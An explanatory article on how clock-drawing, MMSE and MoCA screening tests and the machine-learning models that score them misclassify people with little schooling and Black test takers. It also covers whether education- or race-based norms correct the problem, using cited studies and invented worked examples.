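# Racial and education bias in cognitive screening tests scored by machine learning, and representations meant to reduce it

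## What do cognitive screening tests measure, and how does a machine score them?

Cognitive screening tests are short sets of tasks, such as recalling words, giving the date or drawing a clock, that doctors and researchers use to find people who may have dementia. Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. The tests take minutes, cost little and produce a numerical score. For most of their history people calculated the score by hand, but machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a rule from many examples, now do a growing share of the scoring. A known weakness of the tests is that people with little schooling, and Black people in the United States, often score lower without being ill. A model can reproduce this weakness, depending on what the test measures and which answer it learned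 to give.

### The clock drawing test

In the clock drawing test, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, usually twice. In the first drawing, the command condition, the person has only the examiner's instructions to draw the face, put in the numbers, and set the hands. In the second, the copy condition, the person copies a model clock.

The command and copy clocks test different abilities. According to *FaIRClocks*, a paper on clock drawing and schooling, the command clock requires comprehension, working memory, knowledge of what a clock looks like, planning, skill in constructing shapes, and inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting wrong response. The copy clock depends mainly on visuospatial skill and planning. The choice of time also matters because the words "ten past eleven" lead some people to point a hand at the 10 instead of the 2, according to *Automatic dementia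 screening and scoring by applying deep learning on clock-drawing tests* (Chen, Stromer and colleagues, 2020).

Someone who cannot draw a clock on command but can copy one well has a different problem from someone who fails both tasks. *The Clock Drawing Test* describes CLOX, a two-part version of the test that uses this distinction. Its designers treated the difference between the command and copy scores as a sign of how much executive control (planning and steering one's own actions) contributed to performance, as opposed to skill at drawing shapes.

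In the clock-drawing test, some examiners provide a sheet with the circle already printed on it, and others a blank page. Scoring scales also vary. The common Shulman scale, named after the psychiatrist Kenneth Shulman, has six levels. They run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate) in American survey data, but from 1 (perfect) to 6 (no reasonable attempt) at the German clinic where Chen and colleagues worked. The Rouleau scale gives up to 10 points: two for the face, four for the numbers and four for the hands. It does not define a slight error in placing the hands, so two raters may well disagree about what counts as one.

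### The MMSE, the MoCA and the cut-off

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a 30-point test that takes a clinician 10 to 15 minutes. *MemoCare* (2026), a paper on a mobile screening system, says the test covers orientation to time and place, memory, calculation, language, following commands and visuoconstruction (drawing shapes). The score can affect treatment. *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab admitted people scoring 20 to 28, and that some institutions now require a score in a specific range before they treat.

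The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) also has 30 points and includes a clock drawing. It tests attention, memory, language, visuospatial skills and executive functions, according to the Scimex news item *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia*. A score of 26 or above is generally considered normal.

That 26 is a cut-off, and the tester flags people who score below it for a closer look. Moving the cut-off reduces either missed cases or false alarms but increases the other. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reviewed the MoCA and found that flagging everyone below 26 caught over 94% of people with dementia, but also a high proportion of people without it. *Meta-analysis of Montreal cognitive assessment diagnostic accuracy in amnestic mild cognitive impairment* (2024) cites later studies in which lower cut-offs gave fewer false alarms.

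The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many clock drawings are flagged. The National Health and Aging Trends Study (NHATS), a large American survey, scores clocks from 0 to 5. *Automated Evaluation of Conventional Clock-Drawing Test Using Deep Neural Network* gives a cut-off for that survey that treats only scores of 0 and 1 as a sign of significant decline. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection*, counted scores from 0 to 3 as impaired. Among the 22,491 NHATS drawings they used to train their networks, the first rule would flag about 4% and the second 35%.

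Neither percentage measures how many people have dementia. Parkinson's disease, poor eyesight or little practice with a pen can spoil a clock drawing. Clinicians use more than the score to reach a diagnosis. In Bio-Hermes-001, the study from which Jannati and colleagues took their main data, site staff combined the MMSE with a word-learning test, a questionnaire on everyday activities, an interview and the medical record. Cochrane's review of the MMSE likewise supports using the test as one part of the decision, alongside how the person behaves and manages at home. In *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, found the evidence insufficient to judge whether testing older people without symptoms does more good than harm. An update is in progress.

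### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers evaluate a test or a model by checking its results against labels. A label is the answer, such as "impaired" or "unimpaired", that a model learns to predict and that its makers treat as correct. Suppose 100 older people take a test, and 10 of them are labeled "impaired".

| | Labelled impaired | Labelled unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 36 | 45 |
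| Not flagged | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people labelled impaired whom the test flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people labelled unimpaired whom it does not flag, here 54 of 90, or 60%. The test flags the other 36 of those 90, so its false positive rate is 40%. These numbers are invented but not far from real ones. Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, reports that the Cochrane review of the MoCA found a sensitivity of at least 0.94 and a specificity of at most 0.60 at the usual cut-off.

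A person who is flagged will want to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, here 9 of 45, or 20%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are labelled unimpaired, here 54 of 55, or 98%. Both values depend on how common impairment is. In a memory clinic where 40 of 100 people are impaired, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 36 correct flags and 24 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 60%.

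Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, misleads when one group is small. The test in the table classifies 63 people correctly, while a machine that never flagged anyone would classify 90 correctly. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 75% for the test and 50% for the machine.

These figures all describe a single cut-off, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) covers every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a model scores a random impaired person as more impaired than a random unimpaired one. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so a model that ranked 720 of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.8, while guessing gives 0.5. A model with a good AUROC can therefore still give many false alarms at the cut-off a clinic uses.

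### Imitating a human rater

The most direct way to automate scoring is to train a network to predict a human rater's score from a scan of the finished drawing.

This requires many scored drawings, which NHATS has. Its interviewers have visited Americans aged 65 and over every year since 2011. The survey draws its sample from the enrolment file of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and oversamples Black people and people of advanced age. Participants get two minutes to draw the clock on a blank sheet. The first nine rounds produced more than 47,000 drawings, about 21% of them by Black participants. Trained coders who are not clinicians score the drawings. Each coder first scores 219 practice clocks that two neuropsychology fellows have also scored, and NHATS keeps only the coders who agree with the fellows closely enough.

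Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on these scores. The best was a vision transformer, which divides the image into 196 small squares and learns how they relate to one another. In one version, the network makes five yes-or-no predictions (whether the score is above 0, above 1, and so on up to 4), and the number of yeses is the score. Training can be adjusted to penalise scores that are too high more than scores that are too low. Increasing this penalty cut the share of clocks scored too high from 15% to 9% but lowered accuracy by about two points, so a screening programme can choose which kind of error to reduce.

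On 2,500 drawings kept out of training, the transformer matched the human score exactly 77.5% of the time and came within one point 98.1% of the time. On the practice clocks, its agreement with the two fellows, corrected for chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The fellows agreed with each other at the same level, and the lay coders averaged 0.76. Hu and colleagues also report 98.4% accuracy on a simpler impaired-or-not task, but that figure cannot be relied on, because the sensitivity of 99.4% and specificity of 75.2% given beside it would produce an accuracy of about 84% on their test drawings.

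High agreement with a rater doesn't show that a model can detect dementia, though the two are easily confused. Chen and colleagues reported 96.65% accuracy for "screening" on clocks from the German clinic, but they labeled a clock "pass" if it was scored 1 or 2 and "fail" if it was scored worse, without using the patients' diagnoses.

The network can also learn the raters' mistakes, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Bethmann, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Scoring of Cognition Drawings*, measured how much label quality matters, using cube drawings from a German survey. Interviewers had scored the drawings on the spot, and their scores matched a more careful consensus score 79.8% of the time. Networks trained on the consensus scores were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the interviewers' scores. Part of that gain may be only because consistent labels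 are easier to predict.

General multimodal models, which take in both images and text, can also score clock drawings without any training on clocks. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) gave four of these models written scoring rules and 597 NHATS clocks, about 100 at each score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of the clocks, about the same as a vision transformer trained for the task (91%), but its average error was larger (0.67 points versus 0.52). All four models have since had successors.

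With scores of 3 and below counted as impaired, the models differed far more. The trained transformer had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.85, and GPT-5 had 0.88 and 0.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 0.99 but a specificity of only 0.28, so it flagged 72% of the good clocks as impaired. Claude 4 Sonnet (0.31) and GPT-5.4 (0.45) also had low specificity. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models avoid the ends of the scale. For example, GPT-5 gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 clocks that deserved a 5. This cannot explain the low specificity, since a clock marked down from 5 to 4 still passes.

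Zhang and colleagues call their reference scores human-assigned, but their drawings run to Round 13 of NHATS, and Hu and colleagues' transformer did most of the coding in Round 12 (2022), so some of the agreement may be between two machines.

*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concerns models that read existing scores off scanned MMSE and MoCA forms rather than judging the answers. *MemoCare* scores speech and drawings on a phone, but its developers have not yet evaluated whether the results match diagnoses.

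### Predicting a diagnosis

A second approach uses the finished drawing to predict a diagnosis, or the person's result on another test, instead of the rater's score. This is closer to what clinicians want to know, but accuracy is lower. Bone, Freedman and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision Transformer Approach for Fully Automated and Scalable Dementia Screening*, trained a transformer on 54,027 NHATS clocks and tested it on 522 people with a dementia diagnosis and 340 with normal cognition in Toronto. Its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 74.3% for features that humans had scored from the same clocks. The advantage was small, and a single clock probably does not hold much more information than that. The researchers also tried a relevance factor variational autoencoder (RF-VAE), a network that learns a few separate, meaningful features from unlabelled images. It reached 69.1%.

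Adding facts about the person can raise a model's AUROC considerably. HealthExec reported on an earlier model that predicted dementia from clocks drawn in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.813 from the drawings alone and 0.919 once the researchers added details such as age and education. The drawings were the same, so the improvement came from how those details related to dementia in the sample.

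The make-up of the groups can make a test look more accurate than it is. *Validation of an artificial intelligence-based drawing platform against the Clock Drawing Test* (Sur Ünal, Karabaş and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-scored clocks with a network that rates how well a person has copied a circle, a square and an apple. The network's AUROC was 0.868, and the two hand-scoring scales reached 0.868 and 0.910. But the patients with Alzheimer's disease were on average 15 years older than the healthy controls, so age may explain some of the difference in scores between the groups.

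The network also flagged 14 of the 56 controls (25%), all of whom had done well on the hand-scored clocks. These are false positives by the study's own labels, but Sur Ünal and colleagues interpret them as cases of decline too early for the older test to detect. Only following the 14 people for some years could show whether they were declining.

### Recording the pen

The third approach gives the model a record of how the person drew, captured by a digital pen or tablet, as well as the finished clock. Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, used a ballpoint pen that logged its position to within 0.005 cm, with timing accurate to 13 milliseconds. Software sorted the strokes into face, hands, digits and stray marks, and a person could correct its errors. The researchers used the sorted strokes to compute features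 such as drawing time, pauses, pen speed, missing digits and the angle of each hand, for both the command and the copy clock.

The label was the diagnostic group, with 453 tests from people with memory disorders, vascular cognitive disorders or Parkinson's disease and 406 from healthy Framingham participants. The best classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while computerised versions of the older hand-scoring scales reached at most 0.73 on the same clocks. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues don't give the ages or schooling of the two groups, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them reflects disease.

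They also built models simple enough to work out on paper. One screens for memory disorders with nine items and flags anyone who scores below 10. On the command clock, a person earns 5 points for a full set of digits in order, 5 for an hour hand and 1 for well-placed digits. Well-placed digits on the copy clock add 4, for a total of 15. A person loses 1 point for taking more than a minute over the command clock and 6 for pointing the minute hand at the 10, so the minute-hand mistake alone lowers an otherwise perfect score to 9, which is low enough to be flagged. Making the model this easy to check lowered its AUROC to 0.78.

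Later versions of this system are in use today. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Association of DNA methylation age acceleration with digital clock drawing test performance*, describe one that gives a total score and measures of motor function, drawing efficiency, spatial reasoning and information processing. They applied it to 1,789 Framingham participants, but only 30 of them had not finished high school, so the results provide very little evidence about how well pen measures work in people with little schooling.

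The Digital Clock and Recall, made by Linus Health, adds speech. A person repeats three words, draws both clocks on a tablet and then recalls the words, which takes about three minutes. Jannati and colleagues, some of them Linus Health employees, trained a regression model to predict a person's MMSE score from 307 drawing and speech measures plus age. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 2.43 points on people held out from training and 2.62 in a separate study. They point out that two sittings of the MMSE can differ by about 4 points. But the standard deviation of scores in their sample was 2.81 points, so guessing the average for everybody would have been only slightly worse than using the model. Jannati and colleagues also describe the MMSE as biased against people with less education and against Black and Hispanic older adults, and a model that predicted its scores perfectly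 would reproduce that bias in full.

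## Why do healthy people with little schooling, and Black test takers, score lower?

Schooling affects cognitive test scores in two ways. School gives people practice at holding a pencil, writing numerals and reading a clock with hands, so a healthy person who left after two years will usually draw a worse clock than a healthy person who stayed for sixteen. People with more schooling also tend to develop dementia later. Low scores that come from lack of practice are measurement errors, but those that come from dementia are what the test is meant to find, even if dementia is more common among people with little schooling.

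### Practice and cognitive reserve

The effect of practice is easiest to see in healthy people. Noronha, Barreto and Ortiz (2018), in *The influence of education on performance of adults*, scored clocks drawn by 121 healthy adults, 27 of them illiterate. Scores rose with schooling, and the illiterate adults did significantly worse. The review *Illiteracy and dementia* describes a study in which 100 illiterate people and 100 professionals differed on all seven tests of praxis (carrying out learned movements) and all eight tests of language.

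School also teaches people how to take tests. *Reading fluency as a measure of educational level* notes that neuropsychological tests look much like school tests, and someone who has spent years memorising and calculating on request already has strategies for them. People with more schooling may also score higher partly because they were always good at such tasks. *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment* suggests that this may apply to its South African results, since such people stay in school longer where places in higher education go to the ablest pupils.

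Cognitive reserve is the idea that education and other mental activity help people cope with brain damage, so that someone with more reserve can have more damage before symptoms appear. *Semantic Intrusion Errors Overcome the Impact of Literacy and Educational Attainment* cites studies that link more schooling and better literacy to slower decline and to later onset of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline that is measurable on tests but doesn't stop a person from managing daily life. But in *A prospective cohort study of long-term cognitive changes in older Medicare beneficiaries*, people with only a grade-school education started with the lowest scores and declined the least on two word-recall tests. Those figures are not adjusted for age or health, and scores that start near the bottom of a scale can't drop as far.

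Suppose that dementia lowers the clock score of everyone who has it by 2 points, that lack of practice lowers the score by 1 point, and that dementia is twice as common among people with little schooling. These numbers are invented.

| | Little schooling | Much schooling |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with dementia | 200 | 100 |
| Average score without dementia | 4 | 5 |
| Average score with dementia | 2 | 3 |
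| Average score of the whole group | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The groups differ by 1.2 points on average. Practice accounts for 1 point and the extra cases of dementia for 0.2. A correction should therefore add 1 point to the scores of people with little schooling. Adding 1.2 would make the averages equal, but people with dementia and little schooling would then score higher than equally ill people with much schooling, and the test would miss dementia more often in the group with little schooling.

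Even after the right correction, the test should flag more people with little schooling, because more of them have dementia. If it flags 80% of people with dementia and 20% of people without, it will flag 320 of the 1,000 people with little schooling and 260 of the 1,000 with a lot. Forcing these numbers to be equal would hide real illness. The 1 point is hard to estimate because that requires comparing people without dementia, and a diagnosis can be wrong.

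### Clock drawings at an Amsterdam clinic

Few studies have enough patients with little schooling to measure how often the clock test misclassifies them. *The Clock Drawing Test*, published in December 2025, comes close. It used the records of patients aged 55 to 100 whom doctors had referred to a geriatric day clinic at the Slotervaart hospital in Amsterdam between 2014 and 2017. The researchers included the 503 who had drawn a clock and whose schooling they knew. Geriatricians had diagnosed dementia in 180 of them, MCI in 171 and another condition, such as depression or Parkinson's disease, in 22. The other 130 had no cognitive impairment.

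The clocks received scores from 0 to 7. The main analysis compared the 180 patients with dementia to the 301 with MCI or no impairment, and counted a score below 4 as a sign of dementia.

| Schooling | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75% | 43% |
| Low (elementary school) | 129 | 74% | 62% |
| Middle (secondary school) | 255 | 51% | 77% |
| High (tertiary education) | 86 | 38% | 81% |

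Among patients without dementia, the test wrongly flagged 38% of those with low education and 19% of those with high education. Among patients with dementia, it missed about a quarter of those with low education and 15 of the 24 with high education. It therefore flagged the same share (38%) of highly educated patients with dementia as of patients with low education and no dementia. With a different cut-off, which counted scores below 3 as a sign of dementia, it flagged 33% of the highly educated patients with dementia and 13% of the patients with low education and no dementia.

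*The influence of schooling on cognitive screening test in the elderly*, a Brazilian study, suggests that schooling also protects the scores of people who already have cognitive decline. Among 60 such people living in institutions, the average clock score rose from 1.7 for the seven who had never been to school to 7.0 for the ten with more than 11 years of schooling.

The Amsterdam researchers conclude that the clock test has limited value for people with little education and recommend it mainly for everyone else. Their accuracy figures don't really support this. At the cut-off of 4, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.36 for low education and 0.19 for high education. The test therefore separated patients with and without dementia at least as well in the low-education group. The two groups differed in where their scores lay relative to the cut-off.

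The missing drawings are a better argument. The researchers report that only 11 of 142 patients who had never been to school drew a clock. They did not record why, but presume the others could not do it or were embarrassed to have their drawing judged. If they are right, the 75% and 43% in the table describe an unusual few, and a model that scores finished drawings would have nothing to score for the other 131.

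The types of error did not help to separate the groups either. Two geriatricians in training sorted the errors in 185 clocks, 129 drawn by patients with dementia and 56 by patients without dementia who had little or no schooling. In both groups the most common error was conceptual, meaning the drawing broke a basic rule about how a clock looks or shows the time. Poor spacing or planning came next. A smaller Korean study of 28 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 28 healthy volunteers had found the same.

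Conceptual errors may still be informative in people who know clocks well. Banik, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative clock-drawing errors across dementia etiologies and mild cognitive impairment*, studied 102 patients in Kolkata and excluded anyone who did not know how to read an analog clock. Of the 36 patients with Alzheimer's disease, 32 made conceptual errors, and none of the 19 with MCI did. But the patients with MCI were less ill and had a median of 12 years of schooling, so knowledge of clocks is only one possible reason for the contrast with Amsterdam.

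About half of the Amsterdam patients with low education and no dementia had MCI (31 of 60), so some of the false positives may have been people in real decline. This can't explain the difference between the education groups, because MCI was about as common among highly educated patients without dementia (35 of 62).

The geriatricians also knew the clock scores when they made their diagnoses, which probably makes the test look more accurate than it is. Kronenberger, Kaser and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Clinical Utility from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, found the same problem in five of the six studies they reviewed that tried to tell diagnostic groups apart with a MoCA memory score.

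Migration is harder to rule out as an explanation. All the patients without schooling and 36% of those with low education had a migration background. There were too few of these patients to separate the effect of schooling from that of growing up in another country, where clocks may have been less common.

The study also includes a regression that confounds, or mixes together, two effects of schooling that a correction needs to keep apart. In it, each step up in education roughly halved the odds of scoring below 4. But the regression left out diagnosis, and 53% of the patients with low education had dementia, compared with 28% of those with high education.

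### False positives among Black Americans

US research on race and screening has concentrated on the MoCA. *Classification statistics of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)* (2022) used data on 4,758 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from American research centres. It counted scores of 26 or below as impaired, one point higher than the usual cut-off. This flagged 27% of cognitively normal White participants and 60% of cognitively normal Black participants. Sensitivity to MCI was also higher in Black participants, at 91% compared with 83%. As in Amsterdam, one group scored lower whether or not its members were ill. But participants averaged 16.3 years of schooling, so the difference did not depend on people having missed school.

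*Is the Montreal Cognitive Assessment culturally valid* describes a more mixed sample of 231 older adults, of whom 39% were Black and 43% Hispanic. A cut-off of 23 or below gave an even higher false positive rate, 79%. About half of the participants took the test in Spanish, so language may account for some of the false positives.

*Montreal Cognitive Assessment and Modified Mini Mental State Examination in African Americans* (Sink, Craft and colleagues, 2015) reports the most extreme figure. The researchers tested Black adults with type 2 diabetes in North Carolina and excluded those who showed signs of impairment on other tests. Of the remaining 415, whose average age was 58, 93.5% scored below 26 on the MoCA, and 47.5% scored below the cut-off on an extended, 100-point version of the MMSE. Neither number is a false positive rate, because no clinician assessed whether the participants were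 impaired, and diabetes can affect thinking. Still, Sink and colleagues are surely right that 93.5% is not a believable rate of impairment.

For this reason, *Comparison of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and the Mini-Mental State Examination* (Guerrero-Berroa, Love and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering the MMSE until better tests exist. Its 29 participants, very old Black adults without dementia, averaged 27.2 on the MMSE and 22.2 on the MoCA. The five who had not finished high school averaged 25.0 and 15.6. But the MoCA is harder in some respects for everyone because, as Kronenberger and colleagues note, it gives people five words to remember instead of three and a longer wait before recalling them. An easier test will produce fewer false positives but may miss more cases, and a study without any dementia patients cannot measure how many it misses.

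The MoCA corrects for schooling by adding a point to the scores of people with 12 years of education or less. McCray, Bubu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Efficacy of MoCA Score Corrections*, tested whether the extra point removes the racial difference. They used NACC records of 11,987 cognitively normal people, but compared only about 5,290 of them by race. They sorted participants into three categories by MoCA score and measured how strongly category was associated with race. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), their results work out to 0.19 without the extra point and 0.18 with it.

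The correction could not have had much effect. McCray and colleagues gave the point only to people with less than 12 years of schooling, and the average in their sample was 16, so most participants did not receive it. One point is also small compared with the differences it is meant to offset. In Sink and colleagues' sample, people with at least 16 years of schooling scored 5.4 points higher on average than people with less than 12.

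McCray and colleagues also found that years of schooling correlated more strongly with MoCA scores in Black participants (0.43) than in White participants (0.20). They conclude that schooling matters more for Black people's scores. Schooling may also have varied more among the Black participants, which would raise the correlation by itself.

### What years of schooling leave out

A correction based on years of schooling assumes that a year in one school is worth a year in another. For older Black Americans this is often false. *Acculturation, Reading Level, and Neuropsychological Test Performance Among African American Elders* (Manly, Byrd and colleagues, 2004) lists some of the reasons: many went to school before the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954, their schools received less money and had shorter years, and some pupils missed classes because they had to work. The paper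 also cites a 1935 study by Otto Klineberg, in which Black recruits from northern schools scored higher on average on the US Army's intelligence test than White recruits from southern schools.

Manly's group at Columbia University used reading level to measure what people had actually learned at school. In the reading test, a person names letters and then pronounces single words that become less and less familiar. In a 2002 study, the group matched older Black and White New Yorkers without dementia on years of schooling. The Black participants still scored lower on tests of word learning, memory for figures, abstract reasoning, fluency and visuospatial skill. After the group adjusted for reading level, most of these differences were no longer statistically significant. The exceptions were a drawing test and a test of listing things in a category, such as animals.

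The 2004 study looked at differences among 503 Black New Yorkers aged 65 and over, who had between 0 and 20 years of schooling. A physician had found them free of dementia without using their test scores. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that each measure alone accounted for.

| Test | Years of schooling | Reading level |
|---|---|---|
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 22% | 40% |
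| Naming pictures | 15% | 32% |
| Explaining how two things are alike | 32% | 39% |
| Drawing | 7% | 12% |
| MMSE questions about time and place | 2% | 3% |

When Manly and colleagues put both measures into one model with age, sex and acculturation, years of schooling no longer helped to predict drawing, naming or orientation, while reading level still did. (Acculturation here means how far a person's habits and beliefs had moved from traditional African American culture towards those of the majority.)

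This is good evidence that years of schooling are a poor measure of education, but reading level has weaknesses too. Manly and colleagues point out that it may also reflect general ability, books at home, reading at work and familiarity with tests. Reading level also accounts for much less of the variation in drawing than in most of the verbal tests. This and the drawing difference that remained in 2002 suggest that adjusting for reading level would not fully correct clock scores.

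### What race stands in for

Race does not itself cause a low score. Manly and colleagues describe "Black" and "White" as social and political categories that lack a clear scientific definition and stand in for differences in experience, such as the quality of schooling. These experiences vary widely among Black people. A correction based on race, such as separate norms, would make the same adjustment for a Black person who attended a well-funded school in New York and one who attended a segregated rural school in the South. Manly and colleagues also worry that such a correction leaves the difference in scores unexplained, and that people have often turned to genetics to explain it.

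Race is also associated with differences in health. *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3* (Chan, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,389 NACC participants who had at most very mild dementia symptoms at the start. Among Black participants, 27% had diabetes and 68% had high blood pressure, compared with 10% and 39% of White participants. Both conditions can damage the brain. A correction that removed every difference associated with race could therefore remove some real differences in risk, as overcorrecting for schooling would.

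In this sample, though, these conditions explained almost none of the difference in MoCA scores. Black participants scored 0.483 standard deviations lower than White participants after adjustment for age, sex, years of schooling and clinical course. Adding diabetes, high blood pressure and heart conditions to the model changed the difference to 0.482. Black participants also scored lower on the other 13 measures, and the largest difference was on a picture-naming test.

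Chan and colleagues then compared how scores changed over up to five years. The rate of decline did not differ significantly between Black and White participants on any of the 14 measures. If undetected disease were the main reason for the lower starting scores, those scores would probably have fallen faster. This evidence is limited because the model also adjusted for whether each person's clinical rating worsened, so it compared Black and White people whose illness had followed a similar course. The results show that a given clinical decline came with a similar fall in test scores in both groups, but not whether dementia progresses at the same rate in both. The participants were also volunteers with more schooling than most Americans.

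### Questions that work differently in different groups

A total score can hide the fact that some questions are unfair and others are not. A question has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. Researchers often test for this with item response theory, which gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

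Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates people of higher and lower ability. If θ = 0, a = 1 and b = 0, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If the same question has a difficulty of 1 in another group, a person of equal ability in that group has only a 27% chance.

Iveniuk, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Race/Ethnicity and the Measurement of Cognition*, applied this to an 18-item version of the MoCA from a national survey of older Americans, with 3,377 people in one round and 4,777 in the next. Three of the items cover the clock's outline, numbers and hands. The researchers first fitted a model in which every item worked the same way in all racial and ethnic groups. They then let the items vary between groups one at a time and dropped, in turn, those that most improved the model's fit when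 allowed to vary. They tested the remaining items again with item response models.

Only four of the 18 items proved robust. A score based on these four was as good as the full score at predicting later outcomes, including dementia diagnoses and deaths from dementia. The other 14 items may be only slightly biased, because in samples this large even a slight difference between groups can be statistically significant.

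Other studies find differences between test items too. According to *Discriminative ability of Montreal Cognitive Assessment subtests* (2019), every part of the MoCA helped to predict a clinician's diagnosis in White participants, but naming and abstraction did not in Black participants. *Geriatric assessment for older adults with sickle cell disease* cites a study of 1,419 Black Americans in which 80% scored in the range for MCI. Most of them lost points on copying a cube, recalling words, repeating sentences and abstraction.

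Language and culture can strongly affect scores on a single item. In *The Canadian multi-ethnic research on aging (CAMERA) study*, 74% of White participants repeated the MoCA's sentences correctly, compared with 29% of South Asian and 9% of Chinese participants, although the groups did not differ in their clinical ratings.

These statistical methods can only find items that are unusually hard for one group compared with the rest of the test. If poor schooling made every item harder by the same amount, no item would stand out, and the whole difference in scores would look like a difference in ability.

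## Can norms or separate cut-offs for each group correct the scores?

Psychologists accounted for differences in schooling long before machine learning was used to score cognitive tests. They compared scores with norms, which are tables or formulas giving the typical score of healthy people of a certain age, education or other group. Someone counts as impaired if they score far below what is typical for their group. The result therefore depends on how the norm defines the group, and the fiercest disputes have been about norms that include race.

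### From a raw score to a z-score

The simplest norm is the average score of healthy people. A tester subtracts it from the person's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely healthy people's scores spread. This gives a z-score, where −1 means one standard deviation below average. T-scores put the same information on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* (Alosco, Barr and colleagues, 2023) counted a T-score of 35 or less as impaired, equivalent to a z-score of −1.5 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of healthy people score that low on any one test.

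Regression-based norms replace the single average with a prediction for each person. Gouse, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Generating fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV*, made such norms for Xhosa speakers in a poor part of Cape Town. They gave 14 tests to 114 healthy adults and converted the raw scores to a common scale. For each test, they fitted an equation that predicts the score from sex, age and years of education. A person's z-score is then

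z = (actual score − predicted score) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors among the healthy adults.

Here is an example with invented numbers. On a 30-point test, healthy people average 27 with a standard deviation of 2.5. A regression gives

predicted score = 27 − 0.1 × (age − 70) + 0.4 × (years of schooling − 12)

and s is 2. Two people aged 80 both score 22, and the cut-off is a z-score of −1.5.

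| Years of schooling | Norm | Expected score | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All healthy people | 27 | −2.0 | Impaired |
| 4 | Same age and schooling | 22.8 | −0.4 | Normal |
| 16 | All healthy people | 27 | −2.0 | Impaired |
| 16 | Same age and schooling | 27.6 | −2.8 | Impaired |

With the adjusted norm, the person with 4 years of schooling would count as impaired at 19 points or fewer, and the person with 16 years at 24 or fewer. Adjusting a score for schooling is therefore the same as giving each level of schooling its own cut-off.

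According to research that Gouse and colleagues cite, regression needs 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer people than conventional norms for equally precise results. But a regression equation is only reliable for people similar to those whose data it was built from. The healthy adults in Cape Town had 7 to 13 years of schooling, so their norms can't be relied on for someone who never went to school.

The adjusted scores of these healthy adults no longer correlated with age, sex or education, while scores based on the test publishers' American norms still rose with education. Only a new sample could show that the adjusted norms work, because a regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictors in the sample used to fit it. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 15% of the healthy adults would count as impaired in at least two of seven areas of cognition, which means they chose the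 false positive rate in advance.

### Adding race to the equation

The equation can include race in the same way as schooling. Suppose healthy Black people score 2 points lower on this test than healthy White people of the same age and schooling. With race in the equation, the predicted score of a Black 80-year-old with 16 years of schooling falls from 27.6 to 25.6, and the highest score that counts as impaired falls from 24 to 22.

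If dementia lowers everyone's score by 5 points and scores follow a bell curve, the test flags these shares of each group:

| | White people | Black people, norm without race | Black people, norm with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| With dementia | 84% | 98% | 84% |

The case for race norms is that they equalise both kinds of error. They prevent false positives, which the American MoCA studies showed are a real problem. A false positive can lead to needless worry, further tests or a wrong diagnosis. But with race norms, the test misses 16% of Black people with dementia instead of 2%.

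These are averages, and a norm that is right on average can be wrong for individuals. For example, two Black men aged 80 with 16 years of schooling might both score 23. One went to good schools and scored 28 before he developed dementia. The norm with race wrongly classifies him as normal. The other went to poor schools, is healthy and has always scored 23. The norm without race wrongly classifies him as impaired. A tester who knows only their score, age, schooling and race can't tell them apart, and so will misclassify one of them.

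The equal error rates also depend on the people in the norming sample being healthy. If some of the Black participants have undetected dementia, or brain damage from untreated high blood pressure, the norm includes the effects of disease. If this lowered the predicted score by one more point, the test would flag only 69% of Black people with dementia.

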